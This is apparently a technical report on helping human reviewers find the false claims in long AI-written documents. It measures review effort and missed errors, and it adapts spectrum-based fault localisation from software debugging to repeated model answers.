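# Localising the unreliable parts of long model answers for human reviewers

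## The review problem and how its costs are counted

People now use large language models, programs that write text in reply to a question or an instruction, to draft long factual documents such as briefings, literature reviews and market reports. Most sentences in such a document are usually right, but a few are wrong and look much like the others. A reviewer has to find these errors before the document goes out, and seldom has time to check everything. Methods for localising errors rank the parts of the document by how likely they are to be wrong, so that the reviewer can check the least reliable parts first.

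Software engineers have worked for decades on a similar problem, finding the few lines that make a large program fail without reading all the others. Automated fault localisation ranks the parts of the failing program by how likely each is to contain the fault. Some of its techniques may carry over to long answers, where they would compete with two approaches that researchers developed for text. Attribution links a sentence to the source passages that support it or that caused the model to write it. Claim decomposition splits an answer into short statements that a person or a program can check one at a time. Comparing any of these approaches requires measuring how much work a review takes and what it misses.

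Errors get past reviewers. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian provincial government in which Deloitte cited several fake studies and attributed them to real researchers. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after UBS, the NHS and others said it made untrue claims about them.

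*DealsFlow* (2026), a study of an AI system that screens venture-capital deals, provides measurements rather than anecdotes. Two reviewers rated the 240 distinct cited claims in 20 of the system's reports and judged that the sources fully supported 84.2% of them. Even so, 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. With about twelve cited claims per report, most reports can need correction even when most claims are fully supported. The reviewers also found nine material issues that the reports had omitted, which ranking the reports' sentences could not reveal.

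### Why one score is not enough

Many systems can attach a confidence score to an answer, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. A single score works for "Who is the author of the novel 1984?", where the answer contains one fact, but works badly for "Who is George Orwell?", where the answer contains dozens. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) uses this pair of questions and calls a single score for a long response "both impractical and undesirable", because some of the response's claims may be correct and others invented.

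An answer's average confidence doesn't show which sentences are unreliable. If nine of an answer's ten sentences have a confidence of 0.95 and one has 0.05, the average is 0.86, the same as if all ten had a confidence of 0.86. A reviewer should go straight to the 0.05 sentence in the first case, but may as well start at the top in the second because no sentence stands out.

A single score for a whole sentence can also hide which part is wrong. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpanUQ*, give the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901" (the correct year is 1903). Higher scores mean more uncertainty. The whole sentence gets 0.52, but when its parts are scored separately, "Polish physicist" gets 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" gets 0.12 and "1901" gets 0.81.

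A whole-answer score can help an editor with fifty model-written biographies decide which to open first, but it does not show which parts of a biography to check. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write biographies and scored each biography by its similarity to further answers from the same model. The best score of this type correlated with factual accuracy at between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model.

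### Units of review

So the score has to attach to something smaller, and there are several candidates.

A word is the smallest unit, and it is usually too small because few words are true or false alone. In the Curie example, "was" and "a" get low scores that mean nothing, and "physicist" gets a middling score, although it is correct, because it was a less predictable continuation for the model. A span is a continuous stretch of text that carries one piece of information, such as "1901". Spans can be short enough to show a reviewer exactly where the mistake is.

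A claim is a short statement that a reviewer can check without reading the rest of the answer. Extracting claims from prose takes some rewriting. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, used a language model to split sentences, replace pronouns with names and restore missing dates and causal links. The resulting claims are easy to check, but the rewriting can introduce mistakes. Partly to avoid such mistakes, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, verified whole sentences verbatim. They count a sentence as bad if any part of it is bad. The unit checked can also be a paragraph, but a reviewer sent to a paragraph still has to search it.

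The apparent error rate depends heavily on the unit counted. In the biographies that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for Bouchard and colleagues, an automatic grader found 72% of the claims correct but only 46% of the sentences, because a sentence usually holds several claims and one false claim makes the whole sentence incorrect. Anyone comparing two methods should therefore check that both count the same unit, so that a budget of 20% means the same thing for each.

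### A briefing on a bridge

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a reviewer receives a ten-sentence briefing on the fictional Ellin Bridge. The table gives each sentence and the truth about it in the example.

| | Sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | The Ellin Bridge carried a road over the River Ellin. | True |
| S2 | It was a suspension bridge with steel towers. | True |
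| S3 | It opened in 1934. | False: it opened in 1931 |
| S4 | Drivers paid a toll to cross it. | True |
| S5 | It closed in 1998. | True |
| S6 | Its main span measured 210 metres. | True |
| S7 | It was in service for 64 years. | False: 67 years |
| S8 | The county council owned it. | True |
| S9 | The 1996 inspection report found the main cables beyond repair. | False: the report recommends repairing them |
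| S10 | A newer road bridge stands just upstream. | True |

S3 is a root error, meaning it is wrong in itself. S7 is an inherited error. The model correctly subtracted 1934 from 1998 to get 64, but one of those dates is wrong. A reviewer who checks S7 only against the rest of the briefing will find no conflict.

S9 cites a real document for something the document does not contain. The model also repeats the claim about the cables every time it is asked the same question, which will matter a lot for methods that look for disagreement among repeated answers.

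Mistakes like S9 are also fairly common outside invented worlds. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, describes a report in which the model wrote that the UK competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The model cited the authority's page on the case, which gives the closing date as 3 November. Between 10% and 20% of the claims in such reports failed a check against their citations. One of these was a true claim about the price of a company takeover, with a link to a page that had never existed. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the reviewer is certifying the facts or the citations, which the reviewer should decide before counting errors.

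### Effort and missed errors

The review budget is the number or share of sentences (or claims) that the reviewer can check. A wasted check is a check of a sentence or claim that turns out to be correct. The missed-error rate is the share of the answer's errors that the reviewer has not found when the budget runs out.

Suppose an answer has f errors and a reviewer checks b sentences, h of which contain an error. Then the reviewer has wasted b − h checks, and the missed-error rate is (f − h)/f. In the bridge briefing, f is 3, including the inherited error in S7. A reviewer with a budget of two checks who chooses S3 and S4 wastes one check and misses two of the three errors, a missed-error rate of 67%.

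With a fixed budget, each additional error found means one fewer wasted check and one fewer missed error, so the two measures improve together. When the budget varies, one can improve while the other worsens. For example, checking all ten sentences reduces the missed-error rate to zero but wastes seven checks. A comparison of methods therefore needs either the same budget for all of them or a curve over many budgets.

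*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a queue of whole answers that a team cannot review in full. Its "wrong-answer exposure ratio" is the fraction of wrong answers left unreviewed at a given budget. The paper notes that this ratio often cannot reach zero. With its test set of 720 answers, 360 of them wrong, and a budget of 144 checks, even a perfect ranking leaves 1 − 144/360, or 60%, of the wrong answers unreviewed. Ranking the answers by estimated risk gave a ratio of 0.605, close to the minimum of 0.60. For the bridge briefing with two checks, the minimum is 1 − 2/3, or 33%. A missed-error rate is therefore almost meaningless without the budget and the number of errors.

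These counts leave out omissions, such as the nine in *DealsFlow*, and they ignore how important each error is. Niwa and colleagues had annotators label 1,913 claims from model answers and found that only a quarter directly answered the question; most of the rest were supplementary. A plain missed-error rate gives the same weight to a wrong answer to the question as to a wrong aside. Weighting errors by importance would fix that, but somebody would have to assign the weights.

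### Items and minutes

Counting checks as items assumes that they all cost the same. They don't, and the spread is enormous.

Reported checking times range from seconds to hours per item. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators audited the working logs of AI research systems with the source pages in front of them, and needed 10 to 20 seconds per unit. In the same study, confirming that a question had no answer took about 30 minutes of manual review for each of 25 questions. For *FEVEROUS* (2021), a dataset of claims labelled against text and tables, annotators took an average of 165 seconds per claim, including one or two searches. Niwa and colleagues hired annotators who took about three minutes and cost about $2.50 per judgement, with up to ten candidate web pages already collected for them. At that pace, one person needs 34 minutes to check an average answer of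 11.3 claims. According to Huang and colleagues, a single claim in a research report on a specialist topic can take hours to check, and one report may contain hundreds of claims.

Some of this spread comes from the claims and some from how the reviewer gets the evidence. In a user study in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), participants who received evidence sentences one at a time, best first, read 2.48 sentences before deciding and reached the right verdict 94% of the time. Those who received a selected set read 3.85 sentences and were right 74% of the time. People also work at different speeds and get faster with practice. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) therefore proposes dividing each annotator's time by the same person's time on a baseline task, which seems sensible for anyone who reports minutes.

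Reviewers are short of time. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed 203 peer reviewers, and 178 named time constraints as an obstacle to checking citations.

Suppose that nine of the sentences in the bridge example take three minutes each to review, and that S9 takes twenty because the reviewer has to find and read the inspection report. (These times are also invented.) A budget of two items is then six minutes or twenty-three, depending on whether it includes S9. Park and colleagues account for this by ranking each answer by r × c × h / q, where r is the estimated risk that it is wrong, c is how readily a reviewer could correct it, h is the harm if the error stays, and q is the cost of the review. (This h is unrelated to the count of hits above.) Ignoring c and h, if S9 has a risk of 0.9 and S3 a risk of 0.6, S9 comes first by risk alone. Per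 minute of review, S3 scores 0.20 and S9 scores 0.045, so S3 comes first.

Under a tight budget, however, a rule that favours low-cost, fixable errors may never reach the high-cost ones. Park and colleagues set q to 1 in their main experiments, so those experiments don't test the effect of cost, but the factor c had a similar effect. In the run they break down by error type, the queue caught nearly all the altered numbers at a 20% budget but none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding. They gave overstated scope a low c because it has no single obvious correction. S9 could easily be missed in the same way.

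### Checking without a ranking

Now take away the ranking. The reviewer picks b of the n claims at random and judges each one perfectly. The chance that all b checks miss all f errors is

C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from n. The top counts the selections that contain only correct claims, and the bottom counts all selections. For the bridge briefing with two checks this is C(7, 2)/C(10, 2) = 21/45, or 47%. So almost half the time the reviewer finds nothing wrong in a briefing where three sentences of ten are false. The chance of finding exactly one error is also 21/45, and the chance of finding two is 3/45.

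On average, two random checks find 0.6 errors and waste 1.4 checks, with a missed-error rate of 80%. If a reviewer checks b of n claims at random, each error has a b/n chance of being checked, so the average missed-error rate is 1 − b/n, however many errors there are. The random queue of Park and colleagues had exactly this rate, 0.800 at a 20% budget.

Finding the first error takes far fewer checks than finding the last. If a reviewer checks n claims in random order and f of them are false, the first error turns up on average at check (n + 1)/(f + 1) and the last at f times that. For the bridge briefing, with three false sentences out of ten, these averages are 2.75 and 8.25. Even after nine random checks, there is a 30% chance that the one remaining sentence is false. A reviewer who only needs grounds for sending the briefing back can do fairly well without a ranking, but one who has to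 deliver a correct briefing will end up checking nearly all of it.

### What a clean check is worth

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) addresses how much more a reviewer should trust a document after checking a few claims and finding nothing wrong. It uses the Predictive Value of Pass (PVP), the probability that a document is reliable given that it passed a partial check.

Their model has two kinds of document. A reliable one contains no errors and always passes. An unreliable one contains f errors among n claims, and passes when the b random checks miss all of them, which has the probability q = C(n − f, b)/C(n, b) from above. Let p be the probability, before any checking, that the document is reliable. Bayes' rule then gives

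PVP = p / (p + (1 − p) q)

For the bridge briefing, two clean checks raise the reviewer's confidence from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.467), or 68%.

The model's main prediction is that lengthening a document with true claims, while keeping the numbers of errors and checks fixed, makes each check less likely to land on an error. As a result, q rises towards 1 and the PVP falls back towards p. Bańka and Chudziak tested this on documents they assembled from *FEVEROUS* claims, with two errors in each unreliable document, five checks and even prior odds.

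| Claims in the document | Share checked | Unreliable documents that pass | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 22.0% | 0.820 |
| 80 | 6.25% | 88.0% | 0.532 |

At 80 claims, a clean check is worth about three percentage points, while the overall pass rate climbs from 61% to 94%. An organisation that tracked only its pass rate would conclude that its longer documents were better.

The formula can also be used to find how many checks are needed to reach a target PVP. With two errors and even prior odds, a PVP of 0.8 takes 5 checks for a document with 10 claims and 40 for one with 80. A PVP of 0.9 takes 7 and 53 checks. At the *FEVEROUS* pace of 165 seconds per claim, 5 checks take about 14 minutes and 40 take 110. A target of 0.8 is not especially strict. Bańka and Chudziak show that accepting a document after a pass makes sense only if the PVP is at least L/(V + L), where V is the gain from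 accepting a good document and L is the loss from accepting a bad one. If the loss from accepting a bad briefing is four times the gain from accepting a good one, the threshold is 0.8.

The experiment supports this finding less than it might seem to. Bańka and Chudziak used the dataset's own labels as the checker and drew the checks uniformly at random, so the wording of the claims could not affect the result and the simulation was more or less bound to match the formula (which gives 0.818 and 0.532). The finding's credibility therefore depends on the assumptions, and Bańka and Chudziak state the important ones openly.

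The first is uniform sampling. Every claim has the same chance of a check, which is precisely what a ranking is meant to change.

The other assumption is that reviewers check perfectly, and real reviewers fall well short of this. The specialists whom Huang and colleagues recruited, working alone and within their own fields, judged only 60.8% of test claims correctly. If the bridge reviewer recognised an error only six times in ten, the chance of two random checks finding nothing would rise from 47% to 66%. Reviewers can also reject true claims by mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models a review that proceeds in rounds and ends in rejection at the first failed check. Because the human can make a mistake in any check, a longer review gives a true claim more chances to be rejected.

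The model also requires values for p and f, which no reviewer knows in advance. Even prior odds are a convenient assumption. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering models from 2025, reports at least one major incorrect claim in 22.0% of answers from o3 and 4.8% from gpt-5-thinking. With p set to 0.95 for gpt-5-thinking, an unreliable answer with one error among eight claims passes two random checks 75% of the time, so a clean check raises confidence only from 95.0% to 96.2%. The answer is very probably fine, but the check adds almost nothing to that confidence. Better models make this more common, because their remaining errors are few and scattered.

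### How much a ranking could add

When a reviewer checks b of an answer's n sentences at random, the average missed-error rate is 1 − b/n. This is the baseline that any ranking has to beat, and it requires no computation. If f sentences are wrong, the best possible rate is 1 − b/f, or zero once b reaches f. Where a ranking falls between these two rates depends on how much information its scores carry about which sentences are wrong, and a theorem describes this relationship.

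You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, studies a large pool of items. Each item gets a cheap and noisy score, and a small share α of the pool then gets an expensive check. Let p now stand for the share of items in the pool that are worth finding, which here means false sentences. Let J be the mutual information between the score and the truth, in bits. J is zero if the score is unrelated to whether a sentence is false. If 30% of the sentences are false, J can be at most 0.88, for a score that settles the matter completely. You proves that no selection rule based on the score can achieve a hit rate above

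p + √(J ln 2 / 2α)

where the hit rate is the share of checks that land on a false sentence. Imagine a large stock of briefings like the one on the bridge, with 30% of sentences false and a budget of 20%. The ceiling on the hit rate converts directly into a floor under the missed-error rate.

| Score | Highest possible hit rate | Lowest possible missed-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the errors (J = 0) | 30% | 80% |
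| Very weak (J = 0.01 bits) | 43% | 71% |
| Weak (J = 0.05 bits) | 59% | 60% |
| Perfect (J = 0.88 bits) | 100% | 33% |

(For the last row the formula gives a number above 100%, so the ceiling there is simply 100%. The theorem constrains weak scores and has little to say about strong ones.)

The table is fairly encouraging. A score that carries a twentieth of a bit per sentence is a poor detector by most standards, but it could still cut the missed-error rate from 80% to as little as 60% without any extra checks. These figures are limits, and a real ranking may not reach them. However, a result in You shows that the obvious policy of checking the highest-scoring items achieves gains that grow at the same rate as the limit when the scores are weak.

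When reviewers can check only a tiny share of the pool, the benefit of scoring more items also depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores follow a bell curve, scoring a larger pool for the same number of checks helps very little, because the gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the pool size. If a few items score far above the rest, the gain can grow much faster. For a reviewer with time to check two sentences out of ten, the order of the other eight is irrelevant. A method that reliably ranks one false sentence first is more useful to that reviewer than one that improves the order in the middle of the list, even if the second does better on a measure that averages over the whole ranking.

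You's theorem counts one hit per check, which is too pessimistic for the bridge briefing. The model computed S7 from the opening year in S3, so a reviewer who knows this and corrects the year has found two errors with one check.

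## How spectrum-based fault localisation works in software

Programmers test a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing each output with the correct one. A failed test shows that the code contains a fault, but usually not where. Spectrum-based fault localisation, the most studied family of methods for narrowing the search, compares the code that runs in failing tests with the code that runs in passing ones. It treats statements that run mostly in failing tests as the most suspicious.

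The method needs only a set of tests, at least one of which fails. A coverage tool records which statements each test executes, and the comparison with the correct output supplies the verdict, pass or fail. Together these records form the spectrum, a table with a row for each statement and a column for each test. Four counts summarise each row:

- e_f, the number of failing tests that execute the statement
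- n_f, the number of failing tests that do not execute it
- e_p, the number of passing tests that execute it
- n_p, the number of passing tests that do not execute it

A formula turns the counts into a suspiciousness score for each statement, and the programmer reads the statements in order of score, highest first. The arithmetic takes very little computation. In *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, Jones and Harrold (2005) timed an early tool called Tarantula on programs of a few hundred lines. Computing the scores took a few thousandths of a second, while reading the coverage files took up to 76 seconds.

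### A small program by hand

Jones and Harrold demonstrate the method on a program that should print the middle of three numbers, x, y and z. The fault is in line 7, which reads m = y instead of m = x. The six tests are T1 (3, 3, 5), T2 (1, 2, 3), T3 (3, 2, 1), T4 (5, 5, 5), T5 (5, 3, 4) and T6 (2, 1, 3). Only T6 fails, because the program prints 1 instead of 2.

| Line | Statement | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 (fails) | e_f | e_p | Tarantula | Ochiai |
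|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read x, y, z | • | • | • | • | • | • | 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | m = z | • | • | • | • | • | • | 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | if y < z | • | • | • | • | • | • | 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 4 | if x < y | • | • | | | • | • | 1 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 5 | m = y | | • | | | | | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | else if x < z | • | | | | • | • | 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
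| 7 | m = y (fault) | • | | | | | • | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 8 | else | | | • | • | | | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | if x > y | | | • | • | | | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | m = y | | | • | | | | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | else if x > z | | | | • | | | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | m = x | | | | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | print m | • | • | • | • | • | • | 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Tarantula scores each statement by dividing the share of failing tests that execute it by the sum of that share and the share of passing tests that execute it. The only failing test and one of the five passing tests execute line 7, so the line scores 1/(1 + 1/5), or 0.83. This is the highest score in the program, so the programmer checks line 7 first and finds the fault. Ochiai, a formula borrowed from molecular biology, ranks the statements in the same order.

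T1 executes the faulty line and still passes because its x and y are both 3, so copying the wrong one makes no difference. Software engineers call this coincidental correctness, and it makes stricter methods fail. One such method takes the statements that the failing test executes and removes any that a passing test also executes. In this program it removes all of them, including line 7, the faulty line. Without T1, only line 7 would have remained. Scoring statements instead keeps a faulty one in the search even if passing tests occasionally execute it.

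### What the formulas favour

Researchers have proposed dozens of formulas. Five common ones are below, where F is the number of failing tests (e_f + n_f) and P is the number of passing tests (e_p + n_p).

| Formula | Suspiciousness score |
|---|---|
| Tarantula | (e_f/F) / (e_f/F + e_p/P) |
| Ochiai | e_f / √((e_f + n_f)(e_f + e_p)) |
| Jaccard | e_f / (e_f + n_f + e_p) |
| DStar | e_f² / (e_p + n_f) |
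| Kulczynski2 | ½ (e_f/(e_f + n_f) + e_f/(e_f + e_p)) |

The exponent in DStar is adjustable. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) sets it to 2, as the formula's inventors recommend, and most other studies do the same.

Kulczynski2 is the arithmetic mean of the share of failing tests that execute the statement and the share of tests executing it that fail. Ochiai is the geometric mean of the same two shares, which falls further when one of them is low, and Jaccard falls further still. With an exponent of 1, DStar would rank statements exactly as Jaccard does, but squaring e_f moves up the statements that many failing tests execute. Only Tarantula gives the maximum score of 1 to any statement that runs in at least one failing test and no passing test, even if most of the failing tests never reach it.

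These differences can change which statement comes first. Take three invented statements in a program with 10 failing and 90 passing tests.

| | e_f | e_p | Tarantula | Ochiai | Jaccard | DStar | Kulczynski2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | **1.00** | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.29 | 0.65 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0.93 | **0.60** | **0.43** | 4.50 | 0.60 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.33 | **5.00** | **0.67** |

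When only one test fails, however, all five formulas give the same ranking. Every statement that the failing test runs has e_f = 1 and n_f = 0, so its score depends only on e_p and falls as e_p rises. Every other statement scores zero. Exactly one test failed for 72% of the 310 real Python bugs analysed in *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (Smytzek and Zeller, 2026).

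### What has to be true for the ranking to work

The rankings depend on correct test verdicts. Suppose somebody wrote down the wrong expected output for T5, one of the six tests of the median program, so that T5 counts as a failure. T5 does not execute the faulty line, line 7, which now has e_f = 1, n_f = 1 and e_p = 1. Its Tarantula score drops to 0.67, behind line 6 and level with line 4. Ochiai does much worse, scoring line 7 at 0.50 and dropping it from first place to seventh, below even lines 1, 2, 3 and 13, which every test executes.

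In experiments, the pass/fail verdicts on test runs are usually very accurate. Jones and Harrold, for example, ran a correct version of each program on the same inputs and used its outputs as the expected ones. Someone checking a model's answer has no correct version to compare it with.

A second fault can lower line 7's rank as much as a wrong verdict does. If T5 really had failed because of another mistake in the program, line 7 would have the same counts. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, point out that large programs almost always contain several faults, but that this does no harm if the failing tests reveal only one of them. When the tests reveal several, programmers can fix the first fault they find, rerun the tests and rank the lines again. Jones and Harrold report that Tarantula could find at least one fault in versions of a larger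 program that contained up to five.

The tests also have to take different paths through the code, and adding more that take the same path does not help much. T5 is the only test that executes line 6 but not line 7. Without it, both lines would score 0.80, and the programmer would have an even chance of checking the wrong one first.

Small amounts of coincidental correctness, where a test executes the faulty statement but still passes, are tolerable. Each such test raises the faulty statement's e_p and lowers its score, and a harmless statement can then rank above it. A typical example is code that prints an error message, because it may run only after something has already gone wrong.

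### Ties

Lines 1, 2, 3 and 13 of the median program have identical rows and therefore identical counts, so any formula based on the counts gives them the same score. Adding tests cannot separate them, because every complete run executes all four. Statements can also tie when their rows differ. Different tests execute lines 5, 10 and 11, but each line has e_f = 0 and e_p = 1, and the formulas use only these totals.

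Ties make results hard to compare because researchers handle them differently. The four tied lines occupy places 4 to 7. Jones and Harrold would give each line rank 7, assuming that the programmer checks the faulty one last. Pearson and colleagues would give each the average, 5.5. A tool that left them in source order would put line 1 at rank 4, which would overstate the method's accuracy if the fault were there.

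### How researchers score a ranking

The most popular measure is the EXAM score, the rank of the faulty statement divided by the number of statements. Lower is better, and line 7 of the median program scores 1/13, or 0.08. The same score can correspond to different amounts of work in programs of different sizes. A score of 0.04 means inspecting 4 statements in a program of 100 and 2,000 in a program of 50,000.

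Top-N accuracy is the share of bugs for which a faulty statement appears among the first N. It is closer to how a review budget works. If top-5 accuracy is 30%, a programmer who stops after five checks finds no faulty statement for 70% of bugs. Wasted effort is a count of statements. Smytzek and Zeller count every statement the programmer inspects up to and including the faulty one, plus all statements tied with it, so their figure is slightly higher than the number of wasted checks.

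The same method can look much better on one measure than on another. On 395 real bugs in Java programs, Pearson and colleagues found a mean EXAM score of 0.040 for DStar, which looks excellent, but DStar placed a faulty statement in the top five for only 30% of the bugs and in the top ten for 39%. A bug counts as found in these figures once any one of its faulty statements is reached. About three quarters of real fixes span several statements, and DStar placed all the faulty statements in the top ten for only 23% of the bugs.

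### Planted faults and real ones

Early evaluations used small programs into which researchers had inserted faults. Jones and Harrold tested Tarantula on 122 versions of seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines, with one fault in each version. For 56% of the versions, the programmer would reach the fault after reading less than 10% of the executable code. The strict elimination method did much worse. In 93% of its runs, the programmer would have to read at least 90% of the program.

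Studies of this type then compared formulas. According to the survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), Ochiai and Jaccard outperformed Tarantula, and many later researchers adopted Ochiai.

In 2013 Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, two families of formulas outperform all the others they considered, including Tarantula and Ochiai. One of these formulas is Op2, which is e_f − e_p/(P + 1). The fraction is always less than 1, so Op2 ranks statements by e_f and uses e_p only to break ties. This makes sense if a program has exactly one fault, because every failing test must have executed it. Any statement that a failing test skipped therefore can't be the fault.

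*Theory and practice, do they match?* (Le, Thung and Lo, 2013) checked the result on 199 buggy versions of ten programs. Ochiai and Tarantula both did significantly better than three of the five theoretically best formulas. Ochiai also did better than the other two, though not significantly. The proof is valid, but one of its assumptions fails in many practical settings, so the guarantee doesn't apply there. Such a formula can be fragile. In the median program, Op2 also drops line 7 from first place to seventh when T5 has the wrong verdict.

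These comparisons relied on planted faults, which might not resemble real ones closely enough for the results to be meaningful. Pearson and colleagues collected ten published claims that one method was better than another and tested them separately on 2,995 artificial faults and 310 real ones in the same Java programs. A tool had made the artificial faults through small edits, such as changing a plus to a minus. Seven of the claims held on the artificial faults but none held on the real ones, where four were reversed and six showed no statistically significant difference between the methods.

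| Method | Mean EXAM, artificial faults | Mean EXAM, real faults |
|---|---|---|
| DStar | 0.0510 | 0.0404 |
| Ochiai | 0.0514 | 0.0405 |
| Tarantula | 0.0569 | 0.0429 |
| Op2 | 0.0503 | 0.0476 |
| Metallaxis | 0.0432 | 0.0753 |

Metallaxis, which changes statements and reruns the tests instead of only recording coverage, fell from first place to last in this table, partly because some real faults are in statements the tool cannot change. It ranks those statements at the bottom of its list.

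The choice of coverage formula makes little difference. Pearson and colleagues analysed the variation in EXAM scores and found that most of it came from how hard each bug was to localise. The choice of formula, which researchers had worked on for a decade, explained at most 2% of the rest. Anyone adapting the method to text would probably do best to use Ochiai and work on getting better verdicts and more varied runs.

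Real bugs also include missing code. In about 30% of cases, the fix only adds statements, so there is no faulty statement to rank. Pearson and colleagues worked out by hand where a programmer could have inserted the missing code and counted any of those places as a hit. A fact omitted from a briefing poses the same problem, and there is often no obvious place where it should have gone.

Other studies suggest that even the results on real bugs may overstate how well these methods work. *Evaluating the Impact of Experimental Assumptions in Automated Fault Localization* (2023) examined three common simplifications: that the place a developer fixed is the cause of the bug, that the cause lies in a single statement, and that the search ends at the first faulty statement. On 352 bugs in C programs, such assumptions made localisation methods look up to 38% more effective. In *An evaluation of pure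 spectrum-based fault localization techniques*, Heiden, Grunske and colleagues (2019) concluded that coverage alone is not enough and that tools should also use bug reports and the code's version history.

### Adding more information about each run

Coverage records whether a statement ran, but not what it computed. Smytzek and Zeller tried to add this missing information with "execution features", which include the values of variables, the outcomes of conditions, and the links between where a program sets a value and where it uses it. For each bug, they trained a model to find the features that best separated failing runs from passing ones, and used the result to adjust the scores from the ordinary formulas. Without this adjustment, the formulas ranked a faulty line first 15.3% of the time and in the top ten 47.3% of the time on their 310 Python bugs.

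The weights made almost no difference. They raised first-place accuracy to 16.1%, while random weights reached 17.3%. Weights based on the true location of the fault raised it to 49.4%, so the problem was the shortage of failures rather than the method of adjusting the scores. When only one run fails, many features distinguish it from the passing runs, and the data don't show which of them lie at the fault.

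The same information became useful once the model could learn from other bugs. Smytzek and Zeller trained a second ranker on features and formula scores from all projects but one, then applied it to the remaining project. First-place accuracy rose to 29.0% and top-ten accuracy to 67.9%, and the mean EXAM score fell from 0.237 to 0.080. This is the largest gain in the study, and it required no new tests, although it did require a few hundred bugs with known locations.

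### SemLoc: from executed lines to broken rules

Some faults do not show up in coverage. *SEMLOC* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. The function should subtract the largest number from each entry to keep the intermediate values small, but line 5 adds it instead. The final answer is still correct for small inputs, but for inputs around 1,000 the intermediate values overflow and the test fails. All four tests execute the same lines, so each formula gives every executed line the same score.

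SemLoc records which constraints each test violates, instead of which lines it executes. A language model reads the function and its tests, then writes a few constraints that the values should satisfy, each attached to a particular place in the code. The system inserts the constraints as automatic checks and runs the tests. It then applies Ochiai as usual, except that e_f and e_p count the failing and passing tests that violate a given constraint.

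In the softmax example, one rule is that every value after line 5 should be zero or less. All four tests violate it, so it scores 2/√(2 × 4), or 0.71. Another rule is that every output should lie between 0 and 1. Only the two failing tests violate it, so it scores 1, the maximum. But violations of the second rule are a symptom, because the outputs are wrong only as a result of line 5. (In the bridge briefing, S7 is a symptom of S3 in the same way.) SemLoc gives less weight to rules about final outputs, which is enough to rank line 5 higher in this case.

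SemLoc then checks each suspect line by having the language model rewrite it and running all the tests again. Rewriting the return statement does not make the failing tests pass. Changing the plus in line 5 to a minus makes all four tests pass, so SemLoc ranks line 5 first and marks it as verified.

Yang and colleagues evaluated this on 809 real Python bugs, selecting only faults that lay inside an expression and left the code's structure unchanged. Such faults are hard to locate from coverage, and the best of six coverage formulas ranked the faulty line first in only 16.2% of the programs. In 185 programs, the faulty line tied with at least half of the lines the tests covered. Ochiai on coverage ranked the faulty line first in 2.2% of these programs, compared with 40.9% for the violated rules alone.

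The full version of SemLoc ranked the faulty line first in 81.4% of the 809 programs. A language model that was given the same function and test results in a single prompt, and asked to name the most suspicious lines, did so in 82.0%. The difference is not significant, and the single prompt was slightly better at placing the faulty line in the top five. A model given only the function, without the tests, ranked the faulty line first in 50.0%. So the information in the tests helped a great deal, but building a spectrum from it did not improve the ranking further.

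SemLoc adds a way to tell which answers to trust. The tests verified 68.4% of its first choices, and 93.6% of those were correct. About three quarters of its wrong first choices were among the unverified ones. The models' own confidence was a weaker guide overall, as 84.1% of the answers they gave with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct. The exception was GPT-5.5, the most accurate of the four models, whose confident answers were correct 95.6% of the time, about as often as its verified ones. The advantage of verification may therefore shrink as models improve.

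Of the rules that failing tests violated, 51.9% were wrong because they described something the corrected program does not do. In one function, 17 failing tests violated a wrong rule and only 9 violated the right one, so counting violations would point to the wrong rule. SemLoc could still use the wrong rule, because it only needed a place to try a repair and then ran the tests to check whether the repair worked. A coding agent wrote those tests with access to the corrected version of each function, but a reviewer has no corrected version of a briefing from which to write tests.

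## Building a spectrum from repeated answers

A reviewer with a single briefing has no test suite, but can ask the model the same question again. Language models choose each word partly at random, so ten answers to the same question usually differ in some of their facts. If some answers get an important figure right and others get it wrong, the reviewer can compare what else they claim, much as a programmer compares the lines of code that passing and failing tests run.

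Each part of the software method then has a counterpart.

| In a program | In a long answer |
|---|---|
| A statement | A claim in the briefing under review |
| A test run | A sampled answer |
| The test executes the statement | The sampled answer makes the same claim |
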